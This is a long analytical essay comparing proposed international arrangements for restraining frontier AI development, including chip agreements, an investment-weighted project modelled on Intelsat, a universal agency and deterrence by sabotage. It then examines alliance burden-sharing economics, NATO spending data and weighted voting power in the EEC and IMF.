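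The blueprint would also offer that independence to an enforcement coalition. A country whose banks and army run on American models could lose access to them if it joined an embargo that Washington disliked. With a model of its own, it could take that risk more easily, and its researchers would know how to examine other people's models. But the partnership would be one more frontier developer to restrain, and owning a good model would not give its members the power to stop an American or Chinese one.

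A second plan, from authors at Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that warn of extinction from superintelligence, focuses on enforcement from the start. Middle powers would sign an agreement to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, no member would have to impose penalties, so the first to sign would not face retaliation alone.

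Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and then complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix these steps in advance and all members would take them together, which spreads the cost of retaliation and leaves less to decide in a crisis. Someone would still have to determine whether a country's research had triggered a penalty. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

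The EU and India together would roughly meet both the GDP and population thresholds. Their market would be large enough to make sanctions damaging, and through the Netherlands they could stop new chip factories from getting the best machines. But they could not remove the chips already in American data centres. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can work without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. GDP and population are poor measures of that control.

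Critics of the plan have pointed out that Washington could offer members incentives to leave, one at a time. A co-author conceded that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. The co-author also thought that the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced of the danger. That seems right, but such conviction is a demanding requirement. A government that joined mainly to gain bargaining power would have an obvious reason to leave if Washington offered it enough.

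### Votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is an example of a powerful state sharing formal authority with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

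The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone, but it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a joint system served both aims better. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites in return for a share of the profits, access to the technology and a chance to compete for contracts. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

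Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent. New members would dilute every founder's share, but a limit on their votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5 per cent. The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision it opposed.

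Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on the budget, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within sixty days. The United States then needed only the three non-European allies, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

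Most votes were unanimous. The Americans may have adjusted their proposals to suit the allies, or the allies may have seen no point in resisting, and the voting record doesn't show which.

American control shrank because the Europeans had insisted on a second negotiation. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. They moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for speed and control over the early technical choices. Competition from other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later weakened the consortium, which became a private company in 2001.

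Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would be left out at first, in the hope of making Chinese membership possible, but could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations. Other countries would receive a share of the profits if they stayed below that limit, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did not.

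Investment would determine votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including enforcement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

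If all the equity carried votes, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds threshold. But companies may buy equity but may not vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and the count excluded their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It would then meet the threshold alone, and only the rule about founders would restrain it. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that rule.

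Under either count, the other members could never outvote the United States on a major decision, so they could not vote to enforce the rules against it. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Four governments with a small fraction of the votes could then stop the United States from unlocking the model, the project's most valuable asset. This depends on switches and encryption that work even if American troops are inside the data centres, which is the same hardware problem that Aarne and Petrie face.

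Timing is a more serious problem with the Intelsat comparison. The allies could wait until 1973 for a fairer share because satellites were not going to transform the balance of power in the meantime. The new draft postpones its definitive terms until as late as five years after AGI, when the most important decisions may already have been made. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead grows, but argues that Washington needs its allies more this time because it depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. That dependence gives the allies a good reason to insist on their safeguards at the start.

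The 2026 proposal is unfinished, and its author is unsure whether an international project is better than well-regulated private companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* develops a version of the private alternative, in which investors from many countries hold shares in the companies that build AGI. It argues that this is more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. Foreign shareholders would receive some of the profits, but ordinary shares would not let their governments stop a training run.

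### A universal agency

Belfield also sets out an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and open to states generally. It would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help members gain access to AI, which gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the atomic agency. The atomic agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield expects an AI agency to grow as gradually, possibly over decades.

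Each member state has one vote in the International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference. An AI agency with the same rule would give Kenya as much formal authority as the United States. Punishment, however, would depend on the Secure Chips Agreement. The agency could report that a country was hiding a training run, but only the chip-making states could respond by stopping chip deliveries, so they would have less to fear from a report about themselves.

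Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would go further and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Most of these institutes, like Britain's AISI, answer to a national government, so the network's power to impose a pause would depend largely on whether it could overrule a government about a company in that government's own country. Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests cannot certify a model as safe, so a decision to pause would be a judgement that governments could dispute.

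Governments could narrow such disputes by settling the grounds beforehand. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they agree on warning signs and on which development steps must slow or stop when a sign appears. One candidate sign is rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Since that share is already growing, negotiators might begin by arguing about whether those steps should already slow or stop.

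*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that proposals for an international AI agency face some of the obstacles that have long troubled plans for international control of atomic energy, and that states may not accept the monitoring an agreement would need. Belfield answers three related criticisms, arguing that testing will supply evidence where governments do not agree on the danger, that training needs vast and visible data centres even though software is intangible, and that most assessments of the atomic agency judge it a success.

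The second answer matters most to inspectors and is the most likely to weaken over time. Belfield concedes that the case for these institutions would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The last design is a standoff between rival states, with no formal membership. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with a covert cyberattack and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state knows this and holds back. In this view, the standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and governments do not need a treaty to attack them.

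Each government would pay for its own spies, cyber units and forces and decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. States unable to attack would have no say if deterrence failed, though they would benefit if it held.

The same work recommends keeping chips out of the wrong hands, and suggests that they might need regular authorisation from their provider to keep operating. This is technically close to the licences that Aarne and Petrie describe, but only the seller could authorise the chips. An exporter could therefore switch off its customers' chips, whereas Aarne and Petrie's scheme would let rivals switch off each other's.

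A government that relies on sabotage has to judge how close its rival is, probably from incomplete intelligence and with nobody to check its judgement. Waiting is risky, because a state that falls far behind may lose the ability to intervene. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about bargaining, where lagging states may prefer to use their military and economic leverage early. MIRI expects that states taking the danger seriously may attack pre-emptively, and presents its treaty as a way to give them alternatives.

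Supporters can reply that a treaty would not remove the temptation, since MIRI's draft also permits attacks as a last resort. But the draft normally expects governments to try sanctions and other measures first, while pure deterrence requires no warning. Aarne and Petrie regard mutual shut-off keys as a less volatile version of the same standoff, because a government could stop a rival's chips without destroying them and turn them back on after a settlement.

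### The six designs compared

Governments could combine parts of these designs. Belfield treats the agency, the chip agreement and the allied partnership as reinforcing one another. The middle-power agreement could also use sanctions to push countries into a verification system such as MIRI's. In the table, acting alone means starting, blocking or stopping something important without another government's consent.

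| Design | Who joins | Who pays | Who decides | Who can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led partnership | The United States, chosen allies and companies | Allies and companies share the bill; allies add chips, researchers and energy | The US government, after consultation | The United States; an ally at a chokepoint can withhold its own supplies |
| NATO states and China | NATO members and China | Mainly the United States and China, in forgone AI development | The parties, who must agree on how to relax the cap | Any party can leave in extraordinary circumstances; with keys, any keyholder can halt the others' chips |
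| Middle powers first (the agreement to prevent superintelligence) | States with 20% of world GDP and population | Members, through lost trade and retaliation | Members, mostly in advance through fixed penalties | A member claiming self-defence in an extreme case |
| Votes tied to investment (the 2026 proposal) | Nine founders, then other states and companies | Investors, in proportion to their equity | The United States on ordinary matters; two-thirds majorities on major ones | The United States can block any major decision; a founder with a kill switch may be able to stop the data centres |
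| Universal agency | Potentially every state | Members, on a scale still to be negotiated | Members set standards; chip exporters control the main penalty | Chip-exporting states |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody | Each state funds its own forces; the target bears the damage | Each government for itself | Any state able to carry out sabotage |

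## Who carries the cost: economic models and the data from alliances

Governments may later decline to pay the costs a treaty assigns them. Economists have studied this problem mainly in military alliances, whose members share protection that is hard to withhold from any of them. Economic models predict which members will pay, and researchers can test those predictions against sixty years of NATO budgets.

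Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why NATO's European members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that governments pursuing their own interests would produce this pattern, which some people put down to American virtue or European irresponsibility.

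### Why the largest member pays the most

In their model, each government compares the cost of another unit of protection with that unit's value to itself, ignoring the benefit to its allies. Protection that its allies buy costs it nothing, so it buys less when they buy more.

Suppose two states share a total amount of protection, G, and each unit costs 1. Each state values the total at v·ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm and v measures how much that state cares about protection. One more unit is then worth v/G, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The large state has a v of 100 and the small state a v of 20.

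Alone, the large state would buy protection until the value of another unit, 100/G, fell to its cost of 1. It would stop at 100 units, and the small state would stop at 20. If they form an alliance and the large state buys its 100 units, another unit is worth only 20/100, or 0.2, to the small state, so the small state buys nothing and the large state pays the full cost. Another unit is worth 120/G to the two states together, so the efficient total is 120 units.

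In this case the missing 20 units do little harm, because the last units are barely worth their cost. The harm grows with the number of members. With twenty small states instead of one, the efficient total would be 500, but the large state would still buy 100 and the small states would buy none.

The example exaggerates the imbalance because it assumes that free protection does not change what a government wants to buy. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that free protection leaves a government better off, and that the government may spend part of this gain on more protection. In an all-out war, it may spend the whole gain that way. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation strengthened the Allies. Governments that saw uncontrolled AI as that kind of emergency might also keep paying.

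Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is for members to share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what they gain from it. In the example, the large state would pay five-sixths and the small state one-sixth, and both would then want 120 units. But if this rule covered the whole bill, the small state would pay 20, mostly for protection it used to get free, and end up about 16 worse off. If the rule covered only the additional 20 units, the large state would pay 16.7 for a gain of 18.2, and the small state 3.3 for a gain of 3.6. An enforcement coalition might therefore find it easier to agree on shares of new expenses than to redistribute what its leaders already spend.

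A large member might try to get more out of its allies by threatening to cut its own contribution. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that this works well, since the large member values the protection most and would lose most by carrying out the threat. It also cannot easily expel a small ally whose defeat would strengthen the common enemy. An AI coalition would have the same difficulty with its main benefit, because it could not prevent a global catastrophe without also protecting countries that contribute nothing. It could, however, withhold chips and access to AI services. Forethought's 2026 proposal takes this approach and would cut off AI trade with countries that exceed its limits.

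### How the task changes who pays

The example assumes that every unit of effort adds to the total, no matter who supplies it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods work differently. Under a weakest-link rule, the member who does least sets the level of protection for everyone, while under a best-shot rule the member who does most sets it.

Money for a joint inspectorate follows the adding-up rule, because a salary paid by Norway buys as much inspection as one paid by the United States. The large state therefore overpays, as in the first example.

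Domestic policing is closer to a weakest link. A developer who wants to break the rules can move to the country that polices them least, so one haven can spoil the ban. With the same values as before, the small state stops at 20. The large state would like 100, but any effort it makes above 20 is wasted while the haven remains, so it stops at 20 too. (Both might even stop lower, if each expected the other to do less.)

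At that level, one more unit of policing in both countries is worth 5 to the large state and costs 2, so the large state would gain by paying the small state to do more. If it covered the full cost of the small state's additional effort, it would choose to raise policing in both countries to 50. If the small state also contributed what the improvement was worth to it, the best level for the pair would be 60.

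Hirshleifer says that under this rule each member has a veto over the total. This gives the small state bargaining power it lacks when only money is at stake. The large state gains about 32 by moving from 20 to 50, even after paying for everything, and the small state could demand part of that gain in return for cooperating.

Sabotage of a prohibited project follows the best-shot rule, because once one cyberattack has disabled a data centre, a second adds nothing. The most capable state carries out the operation and decides whether it happens. Suppose an operation would cost that state 50 and be worth 40 to it and 30 to its allies. The group would gain, but the state would not act unless its allies paid it. Now suppose that, at the same cost, the operation is worth 60 to the state and nothing to its allies. It also exposes one ally, a neighbour of the target, to retaliation costing 30. The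 state would go ahead even though the group would lose overall.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that free riding depends on the task. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute in sequence under each of the three rules. They found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The participants did not have to answer to voters or fear retaliation, so the experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how much any government would pay.

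The table applies these rules to the enforcement tasks. The assignments are inferences from how each task works, and several combine rules.

| Task | Whose effort counts | Who would probably bear the cost | Who could decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding inspectors and a technical body | Everyone's, added together | The states that value it most, unless a treaty fixes the shares | Depends on the budget rules |
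| Finding a hidden data centre | Often the best single source | States with satellites and spies; sometimes one customs office | Whoever holds the evidence |
| Policing developers and admitting inspectors | The least strict host | Every host state, perhaps with subsidies | Any host that refuses |
| Withholding chips or chip-making machines | A sole supplier's; otherwise the least strict supplier's | Exporters, in lost sales | The sole supplier, or any rival that keeps selling |
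| Sanctions | The total, less what leaks through the least strict member | Large markets and the target's trading partners | A major trading partner that stays out |
| Sabotage or military force | The most capable attacker's | The attacker, and nearby states exposed to retaliation | The attacker |
| Forgoing frontier AI development | The least restrained developer's | Chiefly the United States and China | Either of them |

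The MIRI draft requires the two leading powers to pay for the inspectorate, which is roughly what the model predicts they would do anyway. Policing is a bigger problem, because the draft does not compensate ordinary parties for it. The inducements and sanctions it relies on would have to give the small state a reason to go beyond 20.

Paying a haven to tighten its rules could also encourage others to become havens. A government that had planned to police its data centres properly might delay until someone offered it money.

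### Private gains from contributing

Contributors often get something for themselves as well. Olson and Zeckhauser gave the example of Portugal, which raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. This was a national aim unrelated to NATO's, but the troops still counted towards the alliance's strength. The economist Todd Sandler and co-authors developed this idea into the joint-product model, in which the same spending produces a public benefit for all members and a private one for the spender. Members are less tempted to free ride when the private share of the benefit is larger.

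Suppose the small state's first ten units of effort each bring it a private benefit of 0.9, perhaps because trained inspectors also help its companies resist espionage. With the 0.2 from shared protection, each of these units is worth 1.1 to the small state and costs it 1, so it supplies all ten. The large state cuts its contribution to 90. Total protection stays the same, but the small state now carries a tenth of the burden.

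The model can also help explain allies that arm together. In *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880–1914*, Conybeare and Sandler applied it to the two blocs that later fought the First World War. They found that countries treated their allies' military effort more as a complement to their own than as a substitute for it, which means they did not tend to cut back when an ally did more.

An AI coalition would create both private gains and private losses. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China all the inspection data, which each would value for its own security, so both have a reason to fund the inspectors beyond the shared benefit. But every blocked sale of chip-making machines costs a Dutch company money, so the Netherlands might do less than a model based only on shared benefits would predict.

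Rivalry can help with funding. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that distrust among allies may lead them to maintain larger, though less well coordinated, forces. The United States and China would probably spend generously on checking each other, but neither would have the same private reason to spend on inspecting a warehouse in Brazil.

### Sixty years of NATO budgets

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on fourteen NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by size of economy and by the share of national income spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 per cent. The correlation between the rankings was statistically significant but far from perfect, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent the second-largest share,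 7.7 per cent, as the Angolan example would suggest.

Their most persuasive evidence came from pipelines and supply depots. NATO members paid negotiated percentages for these, so each had to cover part of any additional cost. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent on them was −0.54, so smaller countries tended to pay proportionally more. The countries and the alliance were the same, but the payment rule was different. The comparison wasn't a clean experiment, because the facilities were in continental Europe, where they brought in foreign money and eventually became the host's property. Private gains may therefore explain part of the result.

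Fixed shares do not guarantee payment either. Among 97 UN members in 1961, larger economies tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions than smaller ones did (correlation 0.40). An AI inspectorate funded by assessments could have the same problem if members faced no consequences for falling behind.

Later researchers tracked budgets over time to see whether countries spend less when their allies spend more. *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015* (George and Sandler, 2018) gave more weight to nearby allies and found that free riding was prevalent throughout. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) divided spending between 1991 and 2022 into categories and found the most free riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. One possible reason is that an ally's aircraft can protect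 its neighbours, while military salaries support jobs at home.

Those results establish a pattern, and *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, by Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, estimates its size using data on 27 allies from 1975 to 2021. If all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1 per cent, a member cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over fifteen years. The immediate cut is much smaller, about 0.016 per cent when estimated over the full period, because military budgets change slowly. Leaving out the United States or adding Russian military spending did not change the main findings.

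This is much milder than the free riding in the worked example, where each extra unit from an ally replaces one of the member's own. If a country responsible for 2 per cent of NATO's spending replaced its own effort one for one, a 1 per cent rise by everyone else would lead it to cut its budget by almost half. The estimated cut is a fraction of 1 per cent. Most of what NATO governments spend evidently buys something that their allies' forces do not provide.

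The evidence for the theory is weaker outside NATO. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's combined GDP were free riding. Alley suggested that bargaining among members may also matter, or that the security an alliance provides is only partly a public good. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) offer another reason for the mixed evidence. They found that alliances were associated with lower military spending when there were strong signals of American support, so a treaty alone may not persuade a government that it can safely spend less.

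NATO's recent figures are harder to reconcile with the simple claim that small members free ride. In 2025, members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related needs such as protecting infrastructure (NATO, 2026). *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) reports the alliance's estimates that Lithuania will spend the largest share on core defence in 2026, at 5.33 per cent, followed by Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. The estimates are 3.17 per cent for the United States, 2.69 for Germany, 2.22 for France and about 2 for Belgium.

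Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that a country near the enemy may value defence more than a distant one. This fits the Baltic states and Poland, but front-line allies were also near the enemy in the 1960s, and the theory set out to explain why they spent little. If a high valuation can explain any large contribution, the theory becomes hard to disprove. The joint-product model offers the more specific explanation that Lithuanian forces defend Lithuania first and the rest of the alliance second. A country's private benefit can also be protection against a fellow member, as with Greece, which has long armed itself against Turkey.

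The European allies and Canada also increased their share of NATO spending from 30.3 per cent in 2021 to 42.7 per cent in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research centre. They account for around $634 billion in 2026, against $850 billion for the United States. The United States still spends more than its share of the alliance's economy. In 2025, it had 52 per cent of the alliance's GDP and accounted for 60 per cent of its spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*.

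The latest increases followed both Russia's invasion of Ukraine and pressure from President Trump, who has hinted at leaving the alliance, and budget totals cannot separate the effects of the two. If doubts about American protection drove some of the rise, that would fit DiGiuseppe and Shea's finding. An AI coalition's leader could in principle use the same tactic, but a threat to stop enforcing is less credible when the leader would also suffer the resulting catastrophe.

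A shared target has not been enough to produce equal effort. In 2014, NATO members pledged to reach 2 per cent of GDP on defence within a decade. *NATO Burden Sharing after the Wales Summit* (Haesebrouck 2022) describes how, in the first five years, some made good progress, others raised spending only modestly, and a few cut it. Even counting who has met a target can be difficult. NATO's annual report for 2025 showed every ally at 2 per cent or more, but revised figures reported by Bayer put Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic below it. According to ICDS, the revision replaced planned spending with actual spending. A coalition enforcing AI rules would have no equivalent of NATO's common accounting rules until its members wrote them, and governments might provide fewer inspectors than they promised, just as some allies spent less than they planned.

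### The air campaign over Libya

Annual budgets measure the forces governments maintain, but not their willingness to use them. NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya is a useful case because participation was voluntary and open to every member. Fourteen of NATO's 28 members and four partners flew about 26,500 sorties (single flights by military aircraft). The United States flew roughly 5,300 of them, France 5,600 and Britain 3,000, according to Aspenia Online. The American share was about a fifth, far below its share of NATO's spending.

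Tim Haesebrouck's *NATO Burden Sharing in Libya* (2017) uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method designed for a moderate number of countries, to explain who did what. The researcher scores each country between 0 and 1 on the outcome, in this case a substantial contribution, and on conditions such as facing a threat or having a left-wing government, then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. The method allows for more than one combination to lead to the same outcome, whereas a simple correlation measures an average effect.

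Haesebrouck combined the economic theory of free riding with explanations based on threats, dependence on allies and domestic politics. The benefits that states hoped to secure mattered in combination with the party in power. Left-wing parties were more inclined than right-wing parties to support the operation, contrary to the usual expectation. A model in which each state is a single actor with a fixed valuation would not capture this, because an election could change the contribution while the threat stayed the same.

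The method identifies patterns among a small set of cases, and its results depend on how the researcher scores them. It cannot establish that a left-wing government would support every intervention. Many people saw the Libya intervention as a humanitarian mission, which may have made it unusually attractive to the left.

More than sixty partners joined the later American-led coalition against Islamic State, but only a handful carried out air strikes, as Haesebrouck notes in *Democratic Participation in the Air Strikes Against Islamic State*. The study attributes this pattern to alliance politics, perceived threat and domestic institutional constraints. The size of an AI enforcement coalition would likewise be a poor guide to how many governments would help to disable a data centre. A parliament might support inspections but refuse to let its forces take part in sabotage.

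### Paying others to join

The worked example predicted that a large state would sometimes pay a small one to do more. Governments regularly do this when assembling military coalitions, as Henke (2019) documents in *Buying Allies*. Henke used archives and interviews to study seven operations in Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf, Iraq, Afghanistan, Darfur and Somalia. In each, one or a few "pivotal states" cared most about the operation, recruited others and paid for much of their participation. The United States usually had this role, though other governments supplied much of the money in the 1991 Gulf War.

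Some payments are deployment subsidies, which cover transport, equipment, training and other costs of the mission. Others are political side deals unrelated to those costs, such as debt relief or a trade agreement. Henke identifies three kinds of recipient, which overlap in practice.

Colombia was willing to fight in the Korean War, and its president was a committed anticommunist, but the country was short of money. It added 1,068 ground troops only after Washington explained that it would cover the cost of $500,000 a month. South Africa was more opportunistic. In 1951 it threatened to pull out of Korea unless it could buy American jets, and it got them for $5,447 each instead of the usual $58,000.

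In 2003, Turkey was what Henke calls a critical contributor, a state whose absence would make the mission much harder. American planners wanted to send about 60,000 troops through Turkish territory to invade Iraq from the north. They offered a $4 billion grant, which Turkey could exchange for a much larger loan, along with $2 billion in military aid and trade concessions. The Turkish parliament refused, and Turkey later negotiated a loan package for a much smaller role.

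Paying foreign troops can save the pivotal state money. During the Vietnam War, the United States paid $5,000 to $7,800 a year to subsidize each South Korean soldier, while an American soldier cost about $13,000. The savings are less obvious in Afghanistan, where the United States spent about $9.4 billion on coalition payments between 2010 and 2015, an average of $85,246 per allied soldier per year.

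The payer may also want many members even if they contribute little. Secretary of State Dean Acheson doubted that the other countries in Korea would help much militarily, but he wanted to show the Soviet Union that the world supported American policy, so even nominal participation was worth paying for. An outsider who counted sixteen countries with ground troops alongside the Americans could have mistaken the result of American bargaining for independent agreement.

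Henke's evidence has limits that matter for forecasting. The seven operations are among the most prominent since 1945, so they illustrate the practice well but are a poor basis for estimating how often payments occur. Both sides prefer to keep the deals secret, and Henke treats the conclusions about recent cases as more tentative. Researchers also struggle to prove that a payment changed a decision. Nigeria sent more than 3,000 troops to Darfur and received debt relief with American support, but British diplomacy and a campaign by charities may also have contributed to the relief.

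In *Constructing Allied Cooperation*, a wider study, Henke analysed 80 coalitions and found that pivotal states built them deliberately, using existing diplomatic ties to learn what potential members wanted. A government with many such ties would have an advantage in assembling an AI coalition because it would know, for example, whether Singapore cared more about chip supplies, a trade agreement or its military relationship with Washington.

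Compensation for blocked Dutch machine exports would resemble a deployment subsidy, and a trade concession for customs records would be a side deal. Both could last much longer than payments for a war. Lost sales recur every year, so the Netherlands could ask for more whenever the arrangement came up for renewal. A chokepoint state would be in a stronger position to threaten the coalition than South Africa was in Korea, because a coalition can replace a small contingent of troops more easily than it can replace ASML.

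### What the contribution figures omit

A NATO member's official contribution depends heavily on how the alliance defines defence expenditure. Military pensions count, but civil defence and payments for war damage do not. Direct military aid to a partner country outside the alliance is also excluded, so giving weapons to Ukraine can leave a member's official contribution unchanged. Spending on a country's own forces counts wherever they serve, so American forces in the Pacific add to the American total.

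Spending figures mostly leave out risk, including the risk to a country that spends little but lets an attacking state use its air base. Sortie counts have a similar weakness, since a refuelling flight far from the front counts the same as a bombing raid. At the 2026 NATO summit, President Trump complained that allies had not helped with American and Israeli action against Iran, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026). An ally could have met every spending target and still refused to help.

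Leaving out forgone AI development would distort the figures even more. Suppose the United States stopped training frontier models and paid for 100 inspectors, while Norway, which has no frontier developers, paid for ten. Norway would appear to contribute more relative to the size of its economy, because the inspectors' budget would not include the much larger American sacrifice.

Contribution figures also don't directly show who decided what the coalition did. In a footnote, Olson and Zeckhauser observe that some allies may supply extra forces in return for more influence over policy, while others may give up influence so that their partners will pay more. The same budgets could therefore arise because a large contributor wanted more control and a small one gave it up, or simply because the large one valued the protection more.

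## Voting power calculated: when a paying member has no say

In 1958 Luxembourg was one of six founding members of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. It paid 0.2 per cent of the general budget, while West Germany, France and Italy paid 28 per cent each, according to CVCE's *Scheme for the allocation of the financial contributions of Member States* (2005). Luxembourg's share of the votes looked generous next to its share of the budget. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave the three large states four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. When the treaty called for weighted voting, a proposal from the European Commission, the EEC's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

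Luxembourg's one vote could never change the result. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Each of those members had an even number of votes, so their combined total was always even.

Luxembourg had no influence over whether the council accepted a Commission proposal as it stood. Textbooks often mention only this case, but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that other decisions followed other rules. When the council acted without a Commission proposal, it needed 12 votes and the support of at least four members. The three large states had enough votes but needed a fourth member, which could be Luxembourg. The treaty also required unanimity to amend a Commission proposal, so Luxembourg could stop the other five from rewriting one.

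An AI treaty could create the same problem by accident. A government that checked only its share of the votes might not notice that its votes could not affect the decisions it cared about most.

### A veto at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, ties votes to money more closely. Each member has a quota, which determines what it pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes, Japan 6.14 per cent and China 6.08 per cent (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The Board of Governors usually needs half the votes to decide, but some important decisions require 85 per cent. The United States can block those alone because it is the only member with more than 15 per cent. Japan, China and Germany could also block them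 by voting together.

At that threshold, a large member can give up some votes without losing its veto. A fall from 20 per cent to 16 would leave the veto intact, but a further fall to 14 would end it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States has done roughly this. It has protected its veto while lowering its voting share over time, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment.

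The veto can delay an increase in the IMF's resources. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, to take effect once members with 85 per cent of total quotas had consented. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), but the United States was not among them. In May 2026 the IMF extended the deadline again, to 15 November. The U.S. Treasury told Congress in its 2027 budget request that the increase would take effect as soon as the United States consented.

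The American administration wanted the increase and asked Congress to approve it two years running. Debevoise and Bombassaro (2026) explain in *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* that the first request failed largely because Washington's budget offices disagreed about how to count the cost. This domestic accounting dispute was enough to delay a change that most of the world had accepted. In an AI coalition too, a legislature might hold a country's real veto, especially over decisions that need its funding.

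China accounted for 17.7 per cent of world GDP in 2024, nearly three times its share of IMF votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has been willing to pay more into parts of the international financial institutions where the money brings little or no voting power. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 per cent of the votes. One widely cited reason was dissatisfaction with its voting share elsewhere. A major state with too small a vote in an AI coalition might similarly keep paying for a while and then set up its own inspectorate.

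### Counting decisive votes

A veto is easy to spot, but the influence of members without one is harder to judge by eye. A voting power index measures how often a member's vote would change the outcome. The best known is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965.

In a hypothetical coalition, five states fund an AI inspectorate and divide the votes in proportion to what they pay. A has 45 votes, B has 35, C has 10, and D and E have 5 each. This rule is attractive to a coalition that needs money. Petróczy cites a model of the IMF by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries are more willing to contribute when contributing brings them votes.

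The council needs 51 votes to act. Calculating the Banzhaf index starts with a list of every combination of members that might vote yes. Each of the five members can vote yes or no, so there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations, including the one in which nobody votes yes. Combinations with at least 51 votes are winning. A member of a winning combination is decisive if removing that member alone would leave fewer than 51 votes.

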